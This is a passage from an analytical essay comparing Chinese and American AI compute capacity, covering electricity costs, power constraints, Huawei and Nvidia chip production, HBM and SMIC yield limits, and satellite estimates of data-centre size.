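China already operates a very large supercomputer built from domestic processors. LineShine, in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 ranking in first place in June 2026, and TOP500 (2026) still ranked it first on 16 November. It has no GPUs. A Chinese network called LingQi connects its about 45,000 processors, which have 304 cores each, or 13.8 million in total.

The ranking uses Linpack, which measures how fast a computer solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit numbers. LineShine achieved 2.198 exaFLOP/s, about 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That is good evidence that Chinese engineers can keep tens of thousands of processors busy on one job using their own network.

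Linpack results are much weaker evidence about AI. The test measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, and a processor that excels at that can be mediocre in the 8-bit and 16-bit formats that AI developers use. The test is also unusually favorable to large machines. Solving N equations takes roughly N³ operations on N² numbers, so the operator can choose a problem large enough to make communication a small share of the work. A developer training a model has less freedom to do this because the useful batch size is limited.

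LineShine's speed depends heavily on the workload. It also ranks first on a second test, HPCG, but at 0.022 exaFLOP/s, or 1% of its Linpack speed. HPCG involves far less arithmetic for each number read from memory, which makes it more like decode than Linpack is.

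## Cost and power accounts: when energy can stand in for better chips

The extra electricity that weaker chips need matters little where power is cheap and plentiful, but it can be the deciding factor where no more power can be bought.

### Three ceilings

The computing speed a developer can install is the smallest of three amounts:

- chip ceiling = chips obtainable × speed of each chip
- power ceiling = power available / power per unit of speed
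- budget ceiling = money available / cost per unit of speed

Performance per watt determines how much computing a fixed power supply can support. It slightly affects how much a fixed budget can support, because electricity is part of the cost, and has no effect on how much a fixed number of chips can support.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 1.9 kilowatts per petaFLOP/s of FP16 compute, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 draws about 0.8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the price of the Huawei system at about $8 million and the Nvidia system at about $2.6 million, both within 10%. Suppose a developer has 100 megawatts, $2 billion, and access to either 100 Huawei systems or 1,000 Nvidia systems.

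| Ceiling (petaFLOP/s) | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | **30,000** | 180,000 |
| Power | 54,000 | **124,000** |
| Budget | 75,000 | 138,000 |

With Huawei's systems, the developer runs out of chips while 44 megawatts are still unused. A second power station would add no computing, and more efficient chips would only save some electricity. With Nvidia's systems, power runs out first, so a chip that does 10% more computing per watt raises output by 10%.

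### What inefficiency costs

ChinaTalk uses average industrial electricity prices of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the United States. Running at full power for a year (8,760 hours), a CloudMatrix uses about 16,300 kilowatt-hours per petaFLOP/s and an NVL72 about 7,100. The next table compares the resulting electricity bills with the purchase price spread over three years, the hardware life ChinaTalk assumes.

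| Yearly cost per petaFLOP/s | CloudMatrix in China | NVL72 in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $8,900 | $4,800 |
| Electricity | $980 | $640 |
| Electricity's share | 10% | 12% |

Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much electricity per unit of speed, but cheaper Chinese power reduces the difference in electricity bills to about $340 a year. The difference in hardware cost is 12 times as large. Even free electricity would save the Chinese buyer only $980 a year, not enough to offset the higher price of the chips. Electricity's share of the cost rises to about a fifth in both countries if the hardware lasts six years, and falls if the chips are often idle.

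A buyer with access to both systems would therefore choose Nvidia's at any electricity price. Efficiency becomes a real trade-off only when the inefficient system is cheaper to buy. For a hypothetical system that draws as much power as a CloudMatrix but costs less than an NVL72 for the same speed, the break-even price of electricity is

hardware saving per year / extra kilowatt-hours per year

If the less efficient chip sells at a 10% discount, the more efficient one is still cheaper overall once electricity costs more than 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The threshold rises to 13 cents at a 25% discount and to 26 cents, nearly three times the American average, at half price. Dwarkesh Patel argues that Nvidia's large customers could save money with a considerably worse chip of their own. At average American electricity prices, a chip that draws this much extra power would have to be at least 17%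 cheaper to do so.

Construction costs add to the penalty. ChinaTalk estimates that a data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt to build in the United States and $6 million in China. The inefficient system needs about one extra kilowatt per petaFLOP/s, so an American operator would spend about $10,600 more on construction. Spread over 15 years, this is about $700 a year, almost as much as the extra electricity. The added expense lowers the threshold for the half-price system from 26 cents to 18.

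Chinese operators do care about their power bills. Trivium China (2025) quotes a report that new power subsidies followed complaints from technology companies about the running costs of domestic chips. The subsidies cut some data centres' bills by up to half, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Zuhair's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency*. On the figures above, halving the price of electricity would reduce a CloudMatrix's yearly cost by about 5%. That would help an operator with thin margins, but a 6% cut in the hardware price would save as much.

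### Electricity's share in training and running models

Other estimates of electricity's share are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), chips in current frontier data centres cost roughly ten times as much as power, so tripling the price of electricity would raise their combined cost by about 18%. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that construction and computing equipment for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the site at its full planned 1.2 gigawatts would cost about $950 million a year. Over three years, that would be 8% of the total cost of construction, equipment and electricity.

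Energy's share of the cost is about the same for a single training run. If xAI's Colossus, as it stood in March 2025, spent 90 days on one run, it would use about 650 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $58 million at the same price. Its 200,000 H100s, at $30,000 each spread over three years, would cost about $490 million for those 90 days.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The electricity to answer a million such messages costs about $54. Agents that write software use much more energy because they read longer inputs and produce longer outputs.

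### The same site in two countries

ChinaTalk also calculated what a 400-megawatt data centre could hold in each country. Because the power is capped, performance per watt matters a great deal. About 312 megawatts go to the AI systems, and the rest to cooling, storage and ordinary processors. The totals below cover three years and include staff.

| | CloudMatrix in China | H200 in China | NVL72 in the United States |
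|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 236,000 | 155,000 |
| Construction ($ billion) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Hardware ($ billion) | 4.2 | 13.8 | 5.6 |
| Electricity ($ billion) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Total ($ billion) | 6.9 | 16.6 | 10.4 |
| Usable FP16 speed (exaFLOP/s) | 128 | 227 | 248 |
| ExaFLOP/s per $ billion | 18 | 14 | 24 |

ChinaTalk concludes that H200s would give China about as much computing per dollar as an American site. But in its own figures, the H200 site provides little more than half as much per dollar, and less than the CloudMatrix site. The H200 figure is probably too low, because it uses a list price of $450,000 for an eight-chip server, and ChinaTalk notes that large operators usually assemble their own.

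The usable speeds also depend on the assumption that chips do 200 operations for every byte they read from memory. At that ratio, memory bandwidth limits all three systems, and the NVL72 falls furthest below its peak speed. Measured by peak speed, the American site would have 2.5 times the computing capacity of the CloudMatrix site, instead of 1.9 times, and 1.7 times that of the H200 site.

If China has power to spare, it can build a second CloudMatrix site. By ChinaTalk's figures, the two would slightly exceed the American site's usable speed for about $14 billion, a third more than the American site costs. They would use twice the power and need about 400,000 Ascend chips, compared with 155,000 Nvidia chips. A government could easily decide the extra money was worth it. But as ChinaTalk points out, Huawei depends on a shrinking stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory, and Tencent cut its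 capital spending by a quarter because it could not get enough chips.

### How much power each country is adding

*Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an opinion piece in Live Trading News, argues that energy will decide the contest between China and the United States. It reports that China added 315 gigawatts of solar and 119 gigawatts of wind capacity in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of all kinds, its most since 2002. In the first nine months of 2026, China added another 253 gigawatts, while the United States planned to add 86 in the whole year.

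Capacity is the most a plant can produce, and wind and solar plants usually produce far less. If solar panels average 15% of their maximum and wind turbines 25%, China's 2025 additions would supply about 77 gigawatts on average. That is still more than twice the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 30 gigawatts.

Most of China's new electricity supply will go to users other than data centres. BloombergNEF projects that data centres will account for 6% of the growth in China's electricity demand from 2024 to 2030, compared with 38% in the United States (cited in Asia Times). Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centres and reported that people there regarded energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025).

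But cheap power has not always produced useful computing. The Strategist, published by an Australian policy institute, describes local governments competing to build data centres in China's energy-rich west and leaving many of them idle. Live Trading News reports that the institute found some western sites running at only 20% to 30% of capacity, and that it blamed weak demand, poor transmission and distance from users. ChinaTalk also blames the shortage of advanced chips. So the empty buildings that Huang offered as proof of China's advantage are partly evidence of overbuilding.

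### Whether power limits American developers

Elon Musk predicted at Davos in January 2026 that, perhaps before the year was out, "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on". Fortune (2026) reported the remark and noted that two large data centres in Santa Clara, Nvidia's home town, might stand empty for years before they get electricity. Ma recounts that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it was more accurate to call his company short of power than short of GPUs. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress".

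Forecasts of demand explain the concern. In 2025 Anthropic expected the American AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and Ostrovsky writes that the sector's data centres could need 100 by 2030. Morgan Stanley, as cited by Live Trading News, forecasts a shortfall of about 49 gigawatts for American data centres by 2028. PJM, the largest American grid operator, buys generating capacity in advance through auctions, and its auction for 2028–29 fell 6.8 gigawatts short of what it needs for a reliable supply. The operator of the main Texas grid also forecasts that it will be unable to meet demand in summer 2028, according to Works in Progress.

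Connecting to the grid is a separate problem from generating power. Before a new plant or data centre can connect, the grid operator must study how it will change the flow of power and whether lines need upgrading. The median wait for a power plant was less than 20 months in 2005 and has since grown to 55 months, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. A region can therefore have enough fuel and generators but no quick way to deliver the power to a data centre.

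Epoch AI accepts that these obstacles exist but expects them to delay construction by months, not years. American supply stagnated, it argues, because demand did, as the roughly constant real price of electricity suggests. Now that developers want more power, they can afford to pay a high price for it, and Epoch AI identifies three main sources:

- **Gas.** GE Vernova and Siemens plan to build well over 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030. Developers can install them beside a data centre and connect to the grid later, as at Abilene.
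- **Solar.** Installation at the 2024 rate would add 200 gigawatts in five years. Epoch AI counts this as only 40 gigawatts for data centres, because they need power at night too.
- **Flexible demand.** Grids have spare capacity except at peak times. One study found 76 gigawatts of it for data centres willing to cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% during those peaks.

The cost of idle chips supports Epoch AI's view that developers will pay more to get power sooner. An NVL72 costs about $4,800 a year per petaFLOP/s whether or not it is running, so a six-month wait for power wastes $2,400. That would pay for nearly four years of electricity at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a developer avoided the wait by paying triple for electricity, the extra cost would take almost two years to use up the $2,400 saved. Small gas turbines derived from jet engines can cost over 50% more than the larger plants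 that utilities prefer, but they take 18 to 24 months to deliver instead of 36 to 48. xAI used gas turbines to open a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days.

The supply of turbines is a weaker point in Epoch AI's case. GE Vernova and Siemens sell worldwide, and American customers provided only about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. But by the end of September 2026, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 122 gigawatts, according to Live Trading News. That is about five years of production at the 24 gigawatts a year it plans for 2028, so a new buyer would have to outbid someone already in the queue. Flexible demand is even less certain. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has tried it on such a scale, and data centre companies opposed PJM's proposal to make it compulsory if too few volunteered.

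Spending more money cannot prevent some delays. After xAI installed its turbines in Memphis, nearby levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply. Live Trading News reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 45 American data-centre projects between April and June 2026.

Power limits particular American developers at particular sites, as Nadella's comment and the empty buildings in Santa Clara show, but it is harder to argue that it limits the whole country for long. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that the long-run bottleneck is chip manufacturing, not power. *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026) reports his estimate that the United States would bring about 20 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity online in 2026. If Musk is right that there will be more chips than power to run them, we would expect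 owners to start switching off their least efficient chips. But in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel said that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. He was speaking only two months after Davos, so this does not settle Musk's forecast for the rest of the year.

### Replacing old chips at a full site

When a site has no power left, an operator can add computing by removing chips that still work. Suppose new chips do r times as much per watt. For every r units of computing the operator buys, it loses one unit of old computing, so

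cost of each added unit = normal price × r / (r − 1)

The table applies this to a site full of H100s, at the 1,500 watts per chip that Colossus needed. The figures for the newer chips are 2,500 watts for each Rubin, as in Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site, and about 2,200 for each B200.

| Replacement for the H100s | Computing per watt (r) | Cost of added computing, relative to the normal price |
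|---|---|---|
| B200, FP16 or FP8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Rubin, FP16 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

Replacing H100s with B200s costs about $35,000 for each petaFLOP/s added. Adding the same capacity at a new American site costs about $23,000, including the building, so replacement makes sense only if the operator cannot get power elsewhere soon enough. For developers who use FP8, replacing old chips with Rubins carries a premium of about 24% of the hardware price, while a new site would cost about $25,000 per GPU to build. Replacement is therefore cheaper if a Rubin and its share of the server cost less than about $105,000, even before counting the proceeds from selling the old chips.

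This leaves out the cost of refitting the old site. An NVL72 rack draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for an ordinary server rack, and needs liquid cooling that many older buildings lack. But the incentive to replace chips grows as they age. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the multiplier falls from about 2.0 for two-year-old chips to 1.35 for four-year-old ones.

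An operator with spare power and too few chips should keep its old chips running. An H100 and its share of the site use about $1,200 of electricity a year at the American price, and it is worth running as long as its output earns more than that plus its other running costs. Better models can raise the value of that output. *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a summary of the March interview, gives this as Dylan Patel's reason for the H100's higher value. Abundant energy therefore lets China keep old accelerators in service that a power-limited American operator would remove, but it does not supply any new chips.

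### When energy makes up for weaker chips

Huang's argument that abundant energy makes up for weaker chips holds only if the buyer can get enough of those chips, and the number needed is rising.

Huawei's newest cabinet holds 64 Ascend 950DTs and draws about 100 kilowatts, while a rack of 72 Rubins draws 180 to 220. Live Trading News calculates that the Rubins do four to five times as much 16-bit computing per kilowatt as the 950DTs. The makers' specifications imply that the ratio is nine to eleven in FP8, an 8-bit format. To match the FP8 computing of one gigawatt of Rubin racks, China would need about 10 gigawatts and 6.3 million 950DTs.

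China could probably find the power, which is about an eighth of the average output of the wind and solar capacity it added in 2025. Huawei would need more than four years to make the chips at its 2026 production rate, which Epoch AI, as cited by Live Trading News, expects to be 1.5 million units.

Energy would become a serious constraint for China too if it could obtain enough chips. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. If those data centres used only Rubin chips, China would need 200 to 300 gigawatts to match their FP8 speed with 950DTs, or about a fifth of the electricity it now uses.

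## Counts of chips and data centres: who can deploy the most

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips. Chip companies often keep exact sales figures to themselves, so Epoch AI infers them for its global database from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). For China, analysts also use the supply of memory, chips they have taken apart, and satellite photographs of cooling equipment. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's is far larger.

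### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

In its 2026 study of Huawei's published roadmap, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 0.88 million and Nvidia's 23 million, which is 26 times as much. Nvidia would lead by that much because it would make about four times as many chips, and its average chip would be about 6.6 times as fast.

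A finished accelerator needs memory, so Epoch AI estimated the Huawei figure from the memory available for each type of chip. The last column below converts Epoch AI's central estimates into H100 equivalents, using each chip's speed relative to the H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
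| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of these chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for prefill. Their memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half the H100's, so the total overstates how much decoding Huawei's output can do.

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units. The smuggling estimate is the weakest part. Epoch AI took the revenue of two Samsung distributors accused of sending HBM to China, counted everything above the usual level as sales of smuggled memory, and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. But smuggled memory accounts for so few chips that even a large error would hardly change the comparison. At the extremes of the study's confidence intervals, Huawei still produces only 6% as much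 computing power as Nvidia.

The number format matters more, because the study measures speed in FP8, where Rubin's lead over the H100 is more than twice as large as in FP16. Nvidia's average of 3.9 H100-equivalents per chip suggests that about a fifth of its 2026 chips are Rubins and the rest are mostly Blackwells. With that mix, the gap would be about 19-fold in FP16.

Software probably widens the gap in practice. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

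### Why memory limits production

Huawei has mostly used 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM, and a 910C needs eight of them. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million foreign stacks, most of them before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. The whole stockpile was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects it to run out this year.

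Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic, from TSMC in violation of export controls. Each 910C uses two. Dylan Patel and colleagues expected that supply to last until about mid-2026 but thought SMIC could take over. By their estimate, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. Five million 910Cs would equal about 3.9 million H100s. Ending the memory shortage would more than quadruple Huawei's output, but Nvidia would still make six times as much.

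Epoch AI uses forecasts in which HBM capacity at CXMT, China's largest memory maker, grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei's share of this output falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and about 1 million in 2028. By then Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million a year.

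The study divides this gap into two factors:

gap in computing = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, it has 11 times as much HBM and gets 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, which reduces the gap to about 100 times. Huawei's memory shortage eases, but the slower arithmetic of its chips becomes nearly as large a handicap.

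Huawei does better on total memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode. Using only Chinese HBM, it would reach 1.4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's computing output, but Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

### Density and yield at SMIC

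SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser, but TSMC is also advancing, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's lead to stay at about twofold until 2030. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error.

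Such errors reduce the yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, then

yield = e^(−D × area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei smartphone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies made on the same process would. The formula gives 18% for a 665-square-millimetre die, the size used in the 910C, and 35% for the 950's dies of about 400 square millimetres. The smaller dies therefore yield nearly twice as much working silicon per wafer. This is probably why Huawei used smaller dies in the 950, even though it has less processing power than the 910C.

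The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put SMIC's 7 nm yield at 26% in September 2026 and TSMC's at 90%, according to Live Trading News. If those figures apply to dies of similar size, TSMC's higher yield and transistor density together give it about seven times as many working transistors per wafer as SMIC.

### Three to four years behind

Epoch AI measures Huawei's lag behind Nvidia by comparing when the two companies ship chips of similar speed. Huawei's 950DT has half the FP8 speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, so Huawei is at least four years behind. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the speed of Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024. Epoch AI concludes that the lag will remain three to four years until at least 2030.

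It also forecasts that Nvidia's best chip will be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. That figure compares Rubin's FP4 speed of 35 petaFLOP/s with the 950's 2 petaFLOP/s, and is out of date because Huawei has since changed its plans. In September 2026 Huawei moved the 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. Rubin would be about nine times as fast as that chip. The 960PR, due later in 2027, would halve the gap again in FP4, but not in FP8.

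The new schedule doesn't clearly shorten Huawei's lag. Tom's Hardware lists the 970 at 14 petaFLOP/s in FP4, about the same as Nvidia's B300 from late 2025, which would put Huawei three years behind. In FP8, the 970 reaches only 3.6 petaFLOP/s, compared with 5 for the B200. Huawei would not pass the B200 in FP8 until the 980 in 2029, five years after Nvidia released the B200.

### LogicFolding

Huawei plans in the longer term to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. A manufacturer bonds matching copper pads on the two dies, so signals can travel a short distance vertically instead of a long way across the surface. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit above each square millimetre of the package. Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 using 5 nm-class dies.

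The company is starting with phones. It reports that its folded 2026 smartphone chip is 54% denser than its predecessor and can either use 41% less power or run at a 13% higher clock speed. Accelerators are much harder to fold. An Ascend gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and stacking concentrates that heat in a smaller area. Yield is another obstacle. If a manufacturer bonded untested dies at the defect rate in the example above, half of the phone stacks would work, but only 1% to 2% would work if the dies were 800 square millimetres. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid much of that loss, and American export controls do not cover the machines that bond tested dies.

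The first Ascend to use LogicFolding is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies too, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. That would give it over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of package area, compared with 137 million for the 2028 Ascends. LogicFolding could help Huawei get around its lack of EUV machines, but Huawei is unlikely to overtake Nvidia if both companies stack dies.

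### The Council on Foreign Relations' estimate

In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire estimated Huawei's computing output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures are from his aggressive scenario, meant as a generous upper estimate.

| Chips made (millions) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, McGuire's median case | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
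| Huawei, McGuire's aggressive case | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Huawei, Epoch AI | 0.8 | 1.5 | – |
| Nvidia, McGuire | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Nvidia, Epoch AI | 4.5 | 5.9 | – |

McGuire's generous case for 2025 was 800,000 chips, which he described as double the highest public estimates. But Dylan Patel and colleagues had estimated 805,000 three months earlier, and Epoch AI now uses 800,000 as its central figure. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between McGuire's two scenarios. The two analyses still give nearly the same share, about 4%, because McGuire's aggressive case assumes more chips from both companies.

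McGuire and Epoch AI differ more in their forecasts. Epoch AI derives Huawei's production from the supply of HBM, whereas McGuire assumes that it doubles from 2026 to 2027 and doesn't consider where the memory would come from. In McGuire's forecast, Huawei's share falls even as it makes more chips, because Nvidia's chips become so much faster. He calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

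### China's total stock

Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese developers can use Nvidia chips bought legally or smuggled in, chips from other Chinese companies, and computing capacity rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds these up.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
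| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total was about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Huawei made more than three quarters of the Chinese-made capacity, so its output is a reasonable guide to the domestic industry.

Company filings give good evidence for the legal purchases. The smuggled and rented totals come largely from simulations that sample plausible values many times, and a single news story can change them a lot. After reports of an alleged plot to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips, the median estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. The overall range that ChinaTalk calls a 90% interval runs from the sum of all the low figures to the sum of all the high ones. If the errors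 are independent, the true 90% interval is narrower.

A companion article by ChinaTalk started from demand and also arrived at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. It estimated that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services need 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips in service are busy about 55% of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. The article then assumed that only 20% of all Chinese accelerators are in use at any moment, and divided the total by that share.

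This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The 558,000 figure already allows for idle time, so the last step implies that four out of five accelerators are in reserve, in transit or otherwise out of service. That is hard to reconcile with a severe chip shortage, even if some western data centres are idle. The total would be 1.9 million if the share in service were 30%, and 5.6 million if it were 10%.

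*China's AI compute centers* (Mengying Tao, 2025) reports a lower, official figure for China of 788 exaFLOP/s of FP16 capacity in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. ChinaTalk later counted 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country. New installations could explain some of the difference, and official statistics may well miss smuggled chips.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a higher and more recent estimate. According to ServerNews, the institute estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents of computing in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027. Those totals include capacity rented abroad, which would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million. American-designed chips would provide about 65% of the 2027 total. The institute also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for AI training as China.

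On these figures, almost a third of the computing available to Chinese developers in 2027 would be outside China. The distance to China hardly matters if a training run takes place entirely within one foreign site, although ChinaTalk cites latency as a reason to doubt that the developers could use this computing for large runs. The new American rule on remote access, which took effect after the institute made its forecast, is a more serious obstacle and could keep the rented total well below 2.8 million.

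Legal exports could have increased China's computing power much faster. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in any year until at least 2028. Actual sales were far lower. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October 2026 would be about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each.

### Measuring Horinger from space

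Analysts can use satellite images to check individual sites. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can use. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of Huawei's largest data centres. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units there, then calculated how much heat they could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts, which is between the capacities of the site's backup generators (230 megawatts) and its substation (304 megawatts).

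Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76%, which would reduce the 286 megawatts to about 217. Three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026, with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment. The analysts could tell which buildings were operating by looking for spinning cooling fans, which leave coloured traces in satellite images because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. They also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside.

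Photographs do not show which chips are inside the buildings. Xataka reports that Epoch AI inferred the types from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. Epoch AI estimated that there were about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The chip count is less reliable than the power estimate because it assumes that Huawei filled the buildings with the chips its sales suggest.

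Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Tennessee, but about 18% of its power, so Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. Colossus 2 is no longer the largest site by power. It has about 946 megawatts, while New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has about 1,037, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

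The largest known single site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. The Chinese site at Horinger reached about 80,000 two years later, in August 2026, but China has larger sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes one, possibly used by ByteDance, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents and a projected 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. New Carlisle had already passed 300,000 in June 2025.

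### Matching Nvidia's output with 910Cs

These counts make it possible to test Huang's argument that China can make up for weaker chips with more of them. By ChinaTalk's conversion, one 910C equals 0.77 H100s. The number needed to match Nvidia's 2026 output is therefore

23 million / 0.77 ≈ 30 million chips

A CloudMatrix 384 draws about 559 kilowatts, or 1.46 kilowatts per chip, so 30 million chips would need about 44 gigawatts. The estimated 1.5 kilowatts per chip at the Horinger site gives almost the same answer, but this is only a partial check because Epoch AI assumed a chip efficiency when estimating what the site contains.

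China already has about 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States, and it has another 50 under construction or announced. *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, reports these figures from SemiAnalysis. New sites typically take 12 to 18 months to build in China and 18 to 24 in the United States. Supplying 44 gigawatts would be a huge project, but the wind and solar plants that China added in 2025 alone should produce more than that on average.

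Thirty million chips would be 20 times Huawei's estimated production for 2026. They would require 240 million stacks of HBM, 18 times the entire foreign stockpile, and 60 million logic dies. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer, and at a 26% yield about 21 of them work, so SMIC would have to process about 240,000 wafers a month for a year. Dylan Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. At $8 million for each CloudMatrix, the hardware would cost about $625 billion.

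China therefore has enough electricity but too few chips. Huang's multiple of four to ten was about right for speed, since China would need roughly five 910Cs to match each chip Nvidia makes. But Huawei makes only one chip for every four that Nvidia makes.

Switching to the 950DT would make matching Nvidia harder. Each one counts as half an H100 and draws about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the cabinet's power, so the total would be about 46 million chips and over 70 gigawatts. The 950DT was designed around the dies and memory Chinese factories can produce, and in FP8 it does less work per watt than the 910C does in the formats it supports. Its advantage is FP4, in which it runs twice as fast as in FP8.

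### The case for faster Chinese growth

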